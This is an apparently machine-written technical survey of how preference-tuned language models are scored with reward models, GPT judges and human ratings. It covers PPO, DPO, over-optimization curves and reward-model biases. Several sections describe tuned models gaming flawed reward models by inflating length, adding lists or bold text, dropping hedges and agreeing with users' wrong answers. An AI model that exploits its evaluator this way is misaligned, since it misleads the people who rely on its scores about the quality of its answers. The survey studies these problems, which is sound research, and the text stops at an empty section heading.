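# Evaluating preference-tuned language models with reward-model scores, GPT judges and human ratings

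## Preference tuning and the three ways its results are scored

Preference tuning is a late stage in training a language model. Developers adjust the model using comparisons (records of which of two answers to the same prompt someone liked better). By then the model has learned to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a very large body of text. Developers have usually also put it through supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which it learns to imitate example answers. Preference tuning normally starts from the resulting SFT model. The wider family of techniques is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), although DPO, one of its two best-known methods, involves no reinforcement learning.

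Comparisons became the standard data for preference tuning because human raters, as Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2024) point out in *RLHF Workflow*, struggle to give accurate absolute ratings and find it easier to choose between two options. The data therefore record which of two answers was better, but not how good either one was. Researchers also lack a direct measure of quality when they want to know whether the tuning worked, so they use three substitutes: the score of a reward model, the verdict of another language model such as GPT-4, and the ratings of people.

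### From one prompt to a reward model

Suppose the prompt is "How do I get a coffee stain out of a wool sweater?" A language model picks each token partly at random, so the SFT model can write two different answers. One recommends blotting the stain and dabbing it with cold water and mild soap. The other recommends a hot wash, which would shrink the sweater. A person reads both and picks the first. The prompt $x$, the preferred answer $y_w$ and the rejected answer $y_l$ become one entry in the training data.

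To learn from many such entries, developers need a rule that connects choices to quality. Nearly all of them use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

The left side is the probability that a person prefers answer $y_1$ to answer $y_2$. The reward $r(x,y)$ is a single number for the quality of answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Two answers with equal rewards each win half the time. A gap of 1 gives the answer with the higher reward a 73% chance of winning, and a gap of 3 gives it 95%. The formula assumes that one number per answer is enough to predict preferences, which rules out circular preferences (A over B, B over C, C over A). Dong and colleagues concede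 that the formula may miss some of the complexity of human preference but defend it as a useful approximation.

Nobody knows the true $r$, so developers train a network to estimate it. They usually take a copy of the SFT model and replace its last layer with one that outputs a single number. This is the reward model, $r_\phi$, where $\phi$ stands for the network's weights. Training minimizes the loss

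$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\left[\log\left(1 + e^{-z}\right)\right], \qquad z = r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is the dataset of comparisons, $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over it, and $z$ is the gap between the two scores. The quantity being averaged is the same as $-\log\sigma(z)$. If the reward model puts the cold-water answer 1 point above the hot wash, that pair adds about 0.31 to the total being averaged. With the order reversed it adds about 1.31. Only the gap enters the formula, so adding 10 points to every score would change nothing, and the zero point is a matter of convention. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, shifted their scores until the human-written summaries in their dataset averaged zero.

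### PPO, DPO and their hybrids

Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is a reinforcement learning algorithm that uses the reward model as its target. It looks for the weights $\theta$ of a language model $\pi_\theta$ that maximize

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\; y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

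The first term is the average reward-model score of answers that the model itself writes. Here $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives to answer $y$, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The second term is a penalty for moving away from a frozen reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, normally the SFT model, and the constant $\beta$ sets its weight. The distance in question is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

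$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

The penalty is zero when the tuned and original models give every answer the same probability. If tuning has made an answer 20 times as likely, the logarithm of that ratio is about 3. With $\beta = 0.05$, the value in the main runs of Stiennon and colleagues, the answer loses 0.15 points of reward. They use the penalty to keep the model from collapsing onto a single kind of answer and to keep its answers similar to those the reward model learned from. When answers are very different from those, the score can keep rising while real quality falls, which is called over-optimization.

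In each round of PPO, the model writes answers to a batch of prompts and the reward model scores them. A separate value network estimates the expected score. The algorithm then makes tokens from better-than-expected answers more likely and tokens from other answers less likely, and it limits how much one update can change the model. PPO needs a lot of memory and compute. Dong and colleagues count four large networks in memory at once, and Stiennon and colleagues needed roughly 320 GPU-days to tune a 6.7-billion-parameter model.

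Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to drop most of it. The objective above has a known exact solution, and in that solution the reward of an answer equals $\beta \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. When one subtracts the rewards of two answers to the same prompt, the extra term cancels. Putting the remainder into the reward-model loss gives the loss of direct preference optimization (DPO):

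$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log\sigma\Big(\beta\,\big(g(x,y_w) - g(x,y_l)\big)\Big)\Big], \qquad g(x,y) = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

The logarithm $g$ measures how much more likely training has made an answer. The other symbols mean what they meant before, but the reward is now computed from the language model's own probabilities. At the start, $\pi_\theta$ equals $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, both logarithms are zero, and the formula gives each answer in a pair a 50% chance of being preferred. If training then makes the cold-water answer 20 times as likely and the hot-wash answer half as likely, the predicted chance that a person prefers the cold-water answer rises to 59% with $\beta = 0.1$. Further training pushes it higher. Pairs that the model still orders wrongly have the largest effect on each update. DPO needs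 no separate reward model and no new answers generated during training.

With perfect optimization, DPO and PPO would produce the same model. In practice the results can differ, because the DPO loss includes only the answers in the dataset. Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) illustrate this in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* with a toy case of three possible answers. The reference model gives the first two a probability of 0.5 each and never produces the third. The dataset contains one comparison, in which the first answer beats the second. The DPO loss reaches its minimum once the second answer's probability is zero, regardless of the third's, so a model that gives the third answer 90% of the time still minimizes the loss. PPO cannot produce that model, because its penalty rules out answers that the reference model never gives. The case is deliberately extreme, and Xu and colleagues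 acknowledge that PPO can exploit the reward model's errors.

Hybrid methods are meant to keep the simplicity of DPO without its dependence on old data. In iterative DPO, the current model writes several fresh answers to each prompt, a reward model picks the best and the worst, DPO trains on that pair, and the cycle repeats. Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026) describe this method in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, and their experiments usually use about three rounds. The other common hybrid runs DPO first and PPO second. In the version Gou and Nguyen (2024) proposed in *Mixed Preference Optimization*, DPO trains on pairs with a large gap in reward, PPO then trains on the prompts whose pairs were hard to tell apart, and the DPO model replaces the SFT model as the reference in the KL penalty.

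DPO is now commonly followed by reinforcement learning. *WildTrace* (2026) lists SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning as the three typical parts of a current recipe. The reinforcement learning often uses GRPO, an algorithm that works without PPO's value network. The small model in *Limite 1B* (2026) was trained briefly with DPO before reinforcement learning.

### Two recurring datasets

Much of the evidence on how these methods compare comes from two datasets of human preferences. The first is HH-RLHF, from the AI company Anthropic, where "HH" stands for "helpful and harmless". In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) hired crowdworkers to chat with language models about anything they liked. At each turn, the worker saw two replies and chose the more helpful and honest one. In a separate task, workers tried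 to provoke bad behavior and chose the more harmful reply, so the other reply is treated as the preferred one in training. Bai and colleagues mostly let the workers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. They dropped comparisons where the preference was weakest and recorded no ties. The public version has about 161,000 pairs for training and 8,550 for testing, according to *Enabling Language Models to Implicitly Learn Self-Improvement* (2023).

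The other is Reddit TL;DR. Users of the forum site Reddit often end a long post with a one-line summary marked "TL;DR" ("too long; didn't read"). Stiennon and colleagues, at OpenAI, filtered some three million such posts down to 123,169, keeping only those with summaries of 24 to 48 tokens so that length would matter less. About two thirds of the posts concern relationships, such as one in which a 20-year-old asks for tips before a first date at the beach. Paid labelers then compared pairs of summaries, some written by people and some by models. The paper reports 64,832 comparisons, but the release that later studies use has about 92,900 for training and 86,100 for validation.

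A rater can check a summary against a short post, but a reply in an open conversation may contain claims that the rater can't check on the spot.

### Why there is no true score

Some tasks have a correct answer. A program, for example, passes or fails its tests, and developers can use that result directly as the reward. Rafailov and colleagues created a similar situation in one experiment by asking for positive film reviews and using a sentiment classifier to define "positive". There is no such test for advice about a sweater. Bai and colleagues chose dialogue because they expected human feedback to help most where intuitions are "easy to elicit but difficult to formalize and automate".

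Older automatic measures are unreliable for comparing outputs from preference-tuned models. ROUGE, long the standard for summaries, counts the words that a summary shares with a human-written one. Stiennon and colleagues found that their labelers preferred the summary with the higher ROUGE score about 57% of the time when both summaries came from SFT models. The figure was about 50%, no better than chance, for summaries from their preference-tuned models.

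One way around the problem is to let a reward model define which responses are better. Zhang and colleagues trained a "golden" reward model, relabeled HH-RLHF with its scores, and used the same model to grade the results. This allows clean experiments on training methods, but the results are correct only by that model's standard. Human ratings are also only a proxy for what users want. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper behind OpenAI's InstructGPT models, used labelers' preferences as its main measure and noted that the labelers could misjudge what the user wanted because they had not written the prompts.

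### Three instruments, one pair of answers

Suppose two preference-tuned models receive a prompt that neither saw in training: "Can I freeze cooked rice?" Both answers here are invented.

- **Answer A:** "Yes. Cool it quickly, freeze it in portions, and reheat it until it steams."
- **Answer B:** "Yes, rice freezes beautifully! It is a staple for billions of people. Leave it on the counter overnight to cool, then bag it. It will keep for months."

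Answer B is warmer and longer, and its advice about the counter could make someone ill.

A reward model receives the prompt with one answer at a time and returns a number, perhaps 1.4 for A and 2.1 for B. The Bradley-Terry formula converts the gap of 0.7 into a prediction that 67% of people would choose B. It matters whether the scores come from a training reward model, which a tuning method optimized or used to label its data, or a held-out reward model, which serves only for evaluation. Both kinds need little compute because they score each answer in a single pass through the network and generate no text.

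A language-model judge (a GPT judge, if it belongs to OpenAI's GPT family) usually receives both answers together, along with written instructions. A typical prompt, from *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026), contains the conversation and the two replies, followed by instructions to write one sentence of comparison and the letter A or B. In the rice example, the output might be a remark that B's storage advice is unsafe, followed by "A". Gou and Nguyen instead had GPT-4 Turbo score each answer out of ten. Each comparison takes one call to a large model, or two if researchers repeat it with the answers swapped.

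A person reads the same material, with instructions or training that vary from study to study, and makes a choice, sometimes with a degree of confidence or a rating from 1 to 7. This is by far the most expensive method. The training comparisons for TL;DR took thousands of labeler hours, and Dong and colleagues call human feedback "extremely expensive" for open-source groups. The expense keeps samples small. Gou and Nguyen had a test set of 4,664 HH-RLHF prompts, but their three human experts rated answers to only 100.

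All three instruments can produce a win rate, the share of prompts on which a model's answer beats that of a fixed opponent. With a reward model, the answer with the higher score wins. A win rate means little unless the opponent is named. In the experiments of Zhang and colleagues, the same DPO model won 79% of comparisons against the base model and 48% against the preferred answers in the dataset. Win rates also depend on how ties are treated. *Contrastive Activation-Guided Zeroth-Order Preference Optimisation for Memory-Efficient LLM Alignment* (2026) counts a win only if the judge picks the same answer when the order of the two answers is swapped, and a tie otherwise.

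The judge has changed over the years. Stiennon and colleagues and the InstructGPT paper used human raters. Rafailov and colleagues then used GPT-4 for both summaries and dialogue, and it became the usual judge in the early papers on DPO and its hybrids. More recent papers use a wider range of judges, including three sizes of GPT-5 in *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026). *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) still reports GPT-4's verdicts on both HH-RLHF and TL;DR.

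A newer judge is not necessarily better for a given task. *Towards Spec Learning* (2026) tested GLM-5.1 and GPT-5.5 as judges on pairs with known labels. Each matched the label on 75% of 40 helpfulness pairs from HH-RLHF. The paper chose GLM-5.1 because it matched the label on 70% of a set of mathematics pairs, while GPT-5.5 matched it on 50%. That set had only 20 pairs, so the difference is four answers.

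## How reward-model scores are computed and where they mislead

To score a preference-tuned model with a reward model, researchers have the tuned model answer prompts it did not see in training, then run each prompt and answer through the reward model. They do the same for an opponent, usually the SFT model, and summarize the scores with measures such as the mean score and the reward-based win rate. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* uses the win rate against the SFT model as its main measure and calls it Gold Reward Accuracy. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) reports both the mean and the win rate.

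### Reading the numbers

Reward-model scores have no fixed zero, and, as Eisenstein and colleagues point out, the zero point can differ from prompt to prompt. One reward model might give most cooking answers about 3 and most legal answers about −2. Another might do the opposite and fit the training data equally well. So a model that averages 2.1 under one reward model is not necessarily better than a model that averages 1.4 under another. The difference between two models' means is meaningful if the same reward model scores both on the same prompts, because each prompt's zero point cancels out. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) compares many reward models after shifting each one's scores so that the starting model averages zero.

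A score gap of 1 reliably means a 73% chance of winning only if the reward model is calibrated, so that answers with a predicted chance of 73% win about 73% of the time. Reward models are not always calibrated. Gao and colleagues trained theirs on labels that didn't reflect how close the two answers were, which made the predicted chances inaccurate, and they had to rescale the scores afterwards.

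The mean and the win rate can disagree about which model is better. In this invented example, one reward model scores models A and B on three prompts:

| Prompt | Score of A | Score of B | Gap | Predicted chance that A wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.0 | 1.0 | +5 | 99% |
| 2 | 1.0 | 2.0 | −1 | 27% |
| 3 | 0.5 | 1.5 | −1 | 27% |

A has the higher mean, 2.5 against 1.5, but loses two prompts of three. Applying the Bradley-Terry formula to the average gap of 1 would suggest that A wins 73% of the time, but applying it to each prompt and averaging the results gives 51%. The mean depends on the size of each gap, while the win rate counts a gap of 0.01 as much as a gap of 5. A few extreme scores can therefore dominate the mean, and an extreme score may reflect an excellent answer or an error in the reward model. The win rate limits the effect of one such error, but it also gives little weight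 to a rare, very bad answer.

### Training and held-out reward models

PPO trains a model to score higher on a reward model, so a high score from that same reward model shows that the optimization worked but is weak evidence that the answers improved. *Random Is Hard to Beat* reports a similar problem with iterative DPO, in experiments where the judge that labeled the training pairs also computed the win rate. When the judge was an older reward model built on DeBERTa, a small language model, some tuned models won more than 90% of comparisons with the SFT model while their average accuracy on standard benchmarks fell by more than 10 points. Stronger reward models gave lower win rates and smaller drops in accuracy.

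Eisenstein and colleagues measured the circularity more directly. They pretrained five copies of the language model T5 that differed only in their random seed, then trained five reward models from each copy, which gave 25 reward models per task and model size. The 25 performed almost identically on ordinary validation data. At the largest size, their accuracy on TL;DR pairs was 71.4% with a standard deviation of 0.8. The researchers then used one reward model to pick the best of several sampled answers and scored the pick with the others. The selecting model gave its picks the highest scores, reward models from the same pretrained copy gave lower scores, and those from other copies gave much lower ones. Two reward models from different copies disagreed on the best of 16 answers more than half the time. Reinforcement learning increased the disagreement because it moved the answers further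 from those in the training data.

Researchers can also score a DPO model with the implicit reward it assigns to an answer, $\beta \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, for example by counting how often the preferred answer in a test pair gets the higher value. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) compared this accuracy with win rates judged by GPT-4 and found little or no correlation for DPO. The DPO loss predicted win rates no better. The direction of change is also misleading, since the implicit reward usually falls during training for preferred answers as well as rejected ones. The reference model has normally just learned to imitate the preferred answers, so almost any movement away from it makes them less likely. In these experiments, win rates at first rose as the implicit reward of preferred answers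 fell, and declined only later.

Scoring with a held-out reward model removes errors specific to the training reward model. If the training reward model overrates answers that begin with "Certainly", for example, a held-out one may not. In their work on HH-RLHF, Bai and colleagues trained two reward models on separate parts of the preference data, tuned a language model against one and measured it with the other. Both scores rose, but a gap opened as the tuned model moved away from its starting point. Eisenstein and colleagues argue that this gap may understate the effect of reward-model errors, because the two reward models shared their pretraining data.

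Their own experiments support the argument. They evaluated tuned models with two judges. One was a larger T5 reward model trained on the same preferences as the training reward models. The other was PaLM-2, a Google language model that had not seen those preferences and was prompted to choose the better answer. The two broadly agreed, but PaLM-2's judgments showed more over-optimization, with win rates falling as the KL divergence grew. A reward model can therefore overrate a tuned model even if it was not used to train that model.

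Using different data would not remove every shared error either. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models, including the leader of a prominent benchmark. All five scored wrong answers higher when they were stated plainly than when they were hedged. When a user suggested a wrong answer to a question that the reward model could otherwise get right, the five favored agreeing with the user in 24% to 63% of cases. Each reward model's scores also correlated, positively or negatively, with how closely text resembled the style of particular language models. These correlations averaged about 0.1 but reached 0.2 to 0.4 for individual models, enough to matter when comparing two tuned models of similar quality from different families. *SteerRM* (2026) found that the internal features with which reward models represent formatting, such as the markers for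 bold text, transfer well from one reward model to another, so a held-out reward model may respond to the same formatting.

Published reward scores, such as those in the tables of Xu and colleagues and of Gou and Nguyen, are hard to interpret without knowing which reward model produced them and what data it shares with the training of the model being scored.

### The over-optimization experiment of Gao and colleagues

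Measuring over-optimization requires knowing the true quality of answers at many points during training, and human ratings on that scale would cost too much. Gao and colleagues instead used the 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT work and treated its scores, the "gold" reward, as the truth. This model labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, always preferring the one with the higher gold score. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these labels. They then optimized language models against a proxy and tracked the gold score, which the optimization never used.

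They optimized with PPO, mostly without a KL penalty, and with best-of-$n$ sampling, which draws $n$ answers from an unchanged language model and keeps the one the reward model scores highest. The KL divergence of best-of-$n$ from the original model is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, which is about 1.8 for 16 answers and about 5.9 for 1,000.

With both methods the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. Writing $d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$ for the distance from the starting model, and setting the gold score at the start to zero, they found that these formulas fit:

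$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants fitted separately for each method, and this $\beta$ is unrelated to the KL penalty in PPO or DPO. Roughly, $\alpha$ measures how quickly the gold score rises at first, and $\beta$ measures how strongly the proxy's errors reduce it. The best-of-$n$ curve peaks at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$ and returns to zero at twice that distance. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ and returns to zero at about 2.7 times that distance, so its decline is more gradual. The researchers chose the best-of-$n$ formula from data up to $n = 1{,}000$ and then confirmed that it predicted the results of a run up to $n = 60{,}000$. They don't expect the reinforcement learning formula to hold very close to $d = 0$, where its slope is infinite.

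For reinforcement learning, $\alpha$ stayed about the same at every proxy size while $\beta$ shrank smoothly as the proxy grew, so larger proxies gave a later and higher peak. More data also helped, but only above roughly 2,000 comparisons; below that, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. A 6-billion-parameter language model started from a better position than a 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less, but both peaked at nearly the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was almost the same.

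PPO used far more KL divergence than best-of-$n$ to reach the same gold score, so equal KL divergence does not mean the two methods have optimized equally. Adding a KL penalty to PPO had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early. It did not improve the gold score at a given KL divergence from the starting model, although the researchers warn that this result may depend on their settings.

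Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in the gold score mainly to answers unlike any in the proxy's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, for example, the proxy may keep giving longer answers higher scores far beyond the point where length helps. By contrast, if the proxy score were simply true quality plus random noise of the same variance, both normally distributed, picking answers with high proxy scores would not make quality fall. Half of each gain in the proxy score would reflect better quality, so true quality would grow more slowly than the proxy score but would never decline.

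The paper acknowledges that its gold reward is itself a reward model with the same architecture as the proxies, so any error the gold model shares with a proxy would count as real quality. The experiment also leaves out the difference between what labelers choose and what people want. Its curves are good evidence for the shape of over-optimization, but they don't show the KL divergence at which a real system will start to get worse.

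The formula also gives a tentative prediction for hybrid methods that refresh their data. If developers train a new reward model $k$ times during training, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same in each round, the final gold score should rise by $\beta d \log k$. Gao and colleagues derived this from their curve but did not test it.

### The same curve without a reward model

Rafailov and colleagues showed in 2024 that DPO is prone to over-optimization even though it doesn't use a reward model to score new answers. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on TL;DR using DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, which replace DPO's loss on the difference in implicit rewards with a squared error and a hinge loss, respectively. For each method, they tried seven strengths of the constraint that keeps the model near its reference. They measured quality by the win rate against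 the dataset's summaries, with GPT-4 as the judge, instead of using a gold reward.

The win rates formed the same hump. As models moved further from the reference, their win rates rose and then fell, and the formula that Gao and colleagues had found for reinforcement learning fit well:

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Its error was half that of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence itself. But a quadratic curve in $d$, which is essentially the best-of-$n$ formula, fit about equally well. The evidence for a rise followed by a fall is therefore stronger than the evidence for the exact equation.

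With a loose constraint, models often reached their best win rate after a quarter of one pass through the data, then got worse as they over-optimized. The 1-billion-parameter model deteriorated almost at once, while the 6.9-billion-parameter model was more robust. IPO was less prone to over-optimization than DPO or SLiC.

No reward model is used here, so the cause cannot be one that misjudges new answers. Rafailov and colleagues trace the problem to the weakness in Xu and colleagues' three-answer example, where a model could minimize the loss while favoring an answer that nobody had compared. They confirmed this in a small artificial task with a single preference between two sequences of choices. All three methods made both sequences in the data less likely and moved a substantial share of probability to sequences outside the data.

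Comparing one DPO model with one PPO model therefore compares only a single point on each method's curve, and either method can lose because its run went past the peak. A fair test needs several constraint strengths and several checkpoints for each method, and an evaluator that neither method optimized. Neither method optimized the GPT-4 win rate used here, but GPT-4's judgments have their own biases, so these curves show a decline in quality as judged by GPT-4.

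### How much optimization the data can support

Gao and colleagues varied the amount of preference data without finding a clean law for it. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, published in September 2026, propose one. They treat the true rewards of possible responses as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. A prompt makes a fraction $p$ of those responses relevant. The developer has $M$ comparisons and may move the model by a KL divergence of at most $K$. The largest possible gain in true reward is then roughly

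$$\Delta \lesssim \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(pM)\}}$$

When $K$ is smaller than $\log(pM)$, further optimization can still help. When $\log(pM)$ is smaller, the data provide no more useful information, and moving the model further only adds risk. $K$ should therefore grow only logarithmically with the amount of data. With $p = 1$, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the limit by only about 40%. The paper also proves that a suitable choice of comparisons can come within a constant factor of the limit.

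The researchers used a reward model with 70 billion parameters as the gold standard and trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on its labels. They sampled 8,192 answers to each of 128 test prompts and measured the highest gold score that best-of-$n$ could reach with each proxy. For the smallest proxy, a curve in $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 80.3% for $\sqrt{M}$ and 57.1% for $M$. The fit stayed good when about a third of the labels were randomly reversed.

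The evidence that returns diminish sharply is strong, but the evidence for the exact formula is weaker. A plain $\log M$ explained 99.0% for the smallest proxy and did slightly better than $\sqrt{\log M}$ with noisy labels, but $\sqrt{\log M}$ did slightly better for the two larger proxies, by a statistically significant margin. The experiment also added data only by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons each, so it did not test the effect of more comparisons on the same prompts. Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted existing answers from an unchanged model, and left tests with human preferences and with actual training to later work.

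### Length and format

Optimization often exploits simple errors in the reward model. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) tuned Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, against a reward model with ordinary GRPO. The model's average answer on Arena-Hard-Auto, a set of difficult user requests, grew from 1,171 tokens to 2,343. In experiments by Eisenstein and colleagues, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the HH-RLHF data were formatted as lists. After reinforcement learning, the share was roughly 50% for several of the tuned models. On TL;DR, summaries doubled in length, and so did the longest passage they shared with the post. Optimization had amplified a slight human preference in the data for longer summaries and more copying.

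*From Lists to Emojis* (2024) extends the finding to bold text, links and emojis. It reports that leading reward models, GPT-4 and human evaluators strongly prefer such patterns, so switching to another kind of evaluator does not necessarily remove the bias. Biased examples making up less than 1% of the training data gave a reward model a significant format bias, which both best-of-$n$ sampling and iterative DPO exploited. According to the paper, this happened because changing the format of an answer is usually easier than improving its content.

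Not all reward models favor length, though. Fein and colleagues tested this with school mathematics problems, where an answer can become longer without becoming less correct. Each problem had a wrong answer of about 184 words, a correct one of about 171 words, and a wordy version of the correct answer of about 477 words. An unbiased reward model would score the correct answer above the wrong one equally often in either version. The DeBERTa reward model, released by the OpenAssistant project in 2023, did no better than chance with the short correct answers but scored the wordy ones above the wrong answers at a high rate. Several newer reward models had the opposite bias and sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long correct one. Their developers had selected training data to remove the preference for length and seem to have overcorrected.

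The direction of the bias therefore depends on the evaluator. On a broader set of answers, the rank correlation between length and score was 0.61 for the older DeBERTa model and 0.27 for one of the newest models. This does not prove bias, since longer answers are sometimes better, but a method that produces longer answers will probably look better under the DeBERTa model. Older reward models are still in use, and *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* computed its TL;DR results with an OpenAssistant reward model from 2023.

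Response length alone also predicts part of a DPO model's implicit reward. Rafailov and colleagues found that it predicts more of the reward for smaller models and for models held close to the reference model, which suggests that a model with little room to change learns the simplest pattern in the data.

### Whether ensembles help

Researchers can average the scores of several reward models so that their errors might cancel. The average is a better guide than a single model's score, and the improvement is larger when the models differ more. Eisenstein and colleagues used single reward models and groups of five to choose the best of several TL;DR summaries, then scored the choices with a larger T5 reward model. The summaries chosen by single models beat the SFT model's 85.3% of the time on average. The rate was 87.3% for groups of five fine-tuned from the same pretrained model and 90% for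 groups of five fine-tuned from different pretrained models.

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) combined reward models cautiously, either by taking the lowest score or by subtracting a penalty when the models disagreed. It found no over-optimization with best-of-$n$, and none with PPO once it added a small KL penalty. However, it measured true quality with a synthetic gold reward. Eisenstein and colleagues worked with human preferences and found that the growth in lists, length and copying persisted with their ensembles, because all the models made the same mistake and so did not disagree.

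Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, put this into a formula. If each of $J$ evaluators has errors of variance $\sigma^2$, and the average correlation between the errors of two evaluators is $\rho$, the error of their average has variance

$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{J} + \frac{J-1}{J}\,\rho\right)$$

Averaging the scores of five evaluators with independent errors cuts the error variance to a fifth of a single evaluator's. If the correlation between their errors is $\rho = 0.5$, averaging five cuts it only to 60%, and no number of evaluators can bring it below 50%. In one of the paper's measurements with real reward models, averaging four models reduced the variance about as much as averaging 1.5 independent ones would.

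Reward models' scores cannot reveal an error that all the models share. If every model overrates long answers by one point, their scores are the same as accurate models would give if long answers really were one point better. Agreement among reward models is therefore weak evidence that they are right, and finding a shared error requires an outside measure of quality.

Afrin and Shihab also compared using five evaluators with using one to choose the best of a small model's 32 answers to each mathematics problem. Using five reduced how much the score overstated quality, but raised the share of correct choices by only 2.8 percentage points. None of the more elaborate ways of combining scores led to reliably better choices than a plain average. The small model solved only 3% of the problems, which limits how far the result applies to stronger models.

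### Whether length corrections help

The simplest correction subtracts a penalty from the reward for every token. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, tuned a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with GRPO, using one of the best open reward models and penalties of 0, 4 or 8 points per 100 tokens. The penalty cut average length from 204 tokens to 170, but the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions with free-form answers, dropped from 56% to 41%. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change. Tuning without the penalty changed neither confidence nor TriviaQA accuracy, so the penalty caused both changes.

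Training a model to be brief probably encourages it to drop hedges, because doing so both shortens its answers and tends to raise their reward-model scores. Fein and colleagues found that reward models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6% when the correct answer came with an expression of uncertainty. Rafailov and colleagues tested a length-regularized version of DPO, which did not stop over-optimization and may have made it worse.

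More careful length corrections have done better. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* rescales rewards according to length instead of subtracting a fixed amount. Its Qwen3-8B model improved from 77.2 to 92.8 on Arena-Hard-Auto, while response length barely changed, from 1,171 tokens to 1,178. This is a large gain, but neither measure would show whether the model had become more overconfident.

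Fein and colleagues corrected the reward model itself. They found the direction in which its internal activations differed between wordy and concise versions of correct answers, then removed the component along that direction before the final score was computed. For the DeBERTa model, the correlation between length and reward fell from 0.61 to 0.07. The researchers also used five corrected reward models to select from 64 answers. For four of the five, the selected answers had a higher length-adjusted win rate than before the correction. Average accuracy on mathematics problems rose slightly, from 62.1% to 62.8%. The same method could not remove the preference for agreeing with users without also weakening the preference for users' correct suggestions.

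Whether a length correction appears to work can depend on how researchers calculate the correlation between length and reward. Lamparth and colleagues re-examined a published method that adjusts scores for length across a whole dataset. It reduced the average correlation from 0.32 to 0.04 when calculated over all prompts together. But a model or a best-of-$n$ procedure chooses among answers to the same prompt, and in that comparison the four newer reward models gave higher scores to shorter answers after the correction. For three of the four, the correlation with length was stronger than before.

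Lamparth and colleagues also prove that no test on a fixed set of answers can distinguish a successful correction of a reward-model bias from one that has moved the bias elsewhere or reduced real quality, even if the tester knows the true quality of every answer in the set. The outcome depends on the answers the tuned model will later write, which depend on the model from which tuning starts. None of 30 published works on correcting such biases reported enough to rule out the bad outcomes. Lamparth and colleagues recommend optimizing against the corrected reward model from at least two different starting models, then measuring changes in the answers' length, confidence and agreement with the user.

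## Whether accurate reward models produce models that people prefer

Developers usually choose a reward model by its accuracy on a test set. Each prompt in the set comes with two or more answers, one of which is known to be the best, and accuracy is the share of prompts on which the reward model scores that answer highest. This test takes minutes. Developers could instead train a language model with each candidate reward model and ask people which of the resulting models they prefer, but that costs far more. Several experiments have checked whether more accurate reward models produce language models that people prefer.

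### RewardBench and RewardBench 2

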